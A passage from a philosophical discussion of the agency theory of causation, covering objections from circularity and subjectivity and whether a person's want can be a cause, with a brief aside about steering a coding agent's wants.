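They had to explain causes that nobody could use as a means, such as the movements of the Earth's crust that lead to earthquakes. They answered that these resemble, in the relevant respects, processes that people can control. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that we can't fully describe the conditions under which we make causal claims by appealing only to our perspective as agents. Woodward objected that the theory makes causation too subjective. Price has replied that it differs less from Woodward's theory than Woodward believes, and that its subjectivity, properly understood,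 is harmless.

"Bringing about" already sounds like "causing", so the definition looks circular. Menzies and Price answered that we don't learn the phrase from a definition. Just as a child learns "red" by seeing red things, it learns what bringing something about is by doing it, long before it has a general notion of cause. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, use a similar idea to help Woodward. Because his definition of an intervention already uses causal words, it is unclear how anyone could first acquire causal knowledge. They argue that a learner can start with a more primitive notion of causation, based on agency, and develop Woodward's notion from it. Hazard's baby, which kicks and finds out what follows, would be such a learner.

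The circularity is harder to avoid when the supposed cause is the will itself. On the agency theory, the woman's want made her arm rise if a free agent could raise the arm by producing the want. Suppose this agent is the woman. She doesn't raise her arm by first producing a want. If she did, she would have to produce the want freely, and we would have to ask what part her will played in producing it.

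Suppose instead that the agent is somebody else. A friend could make her want to wave by walking into the room, and her arm would go up. The definition now works, and it makes clear what it means to say that her want caused the movement. It works even better for a coding agent, because a researcher can install a want by steering and see whether the edits follow. But this leaves the researcher's own will unexplained. A second researcher could study the first by the same method, and a third could study the second. On this theory, any particular person's wanting can therefore be a cause, as long as somebody else could make use of it. But the theory can't explain in the same way what it is to act freely at all, because every explanation it gives assumes a free agent.
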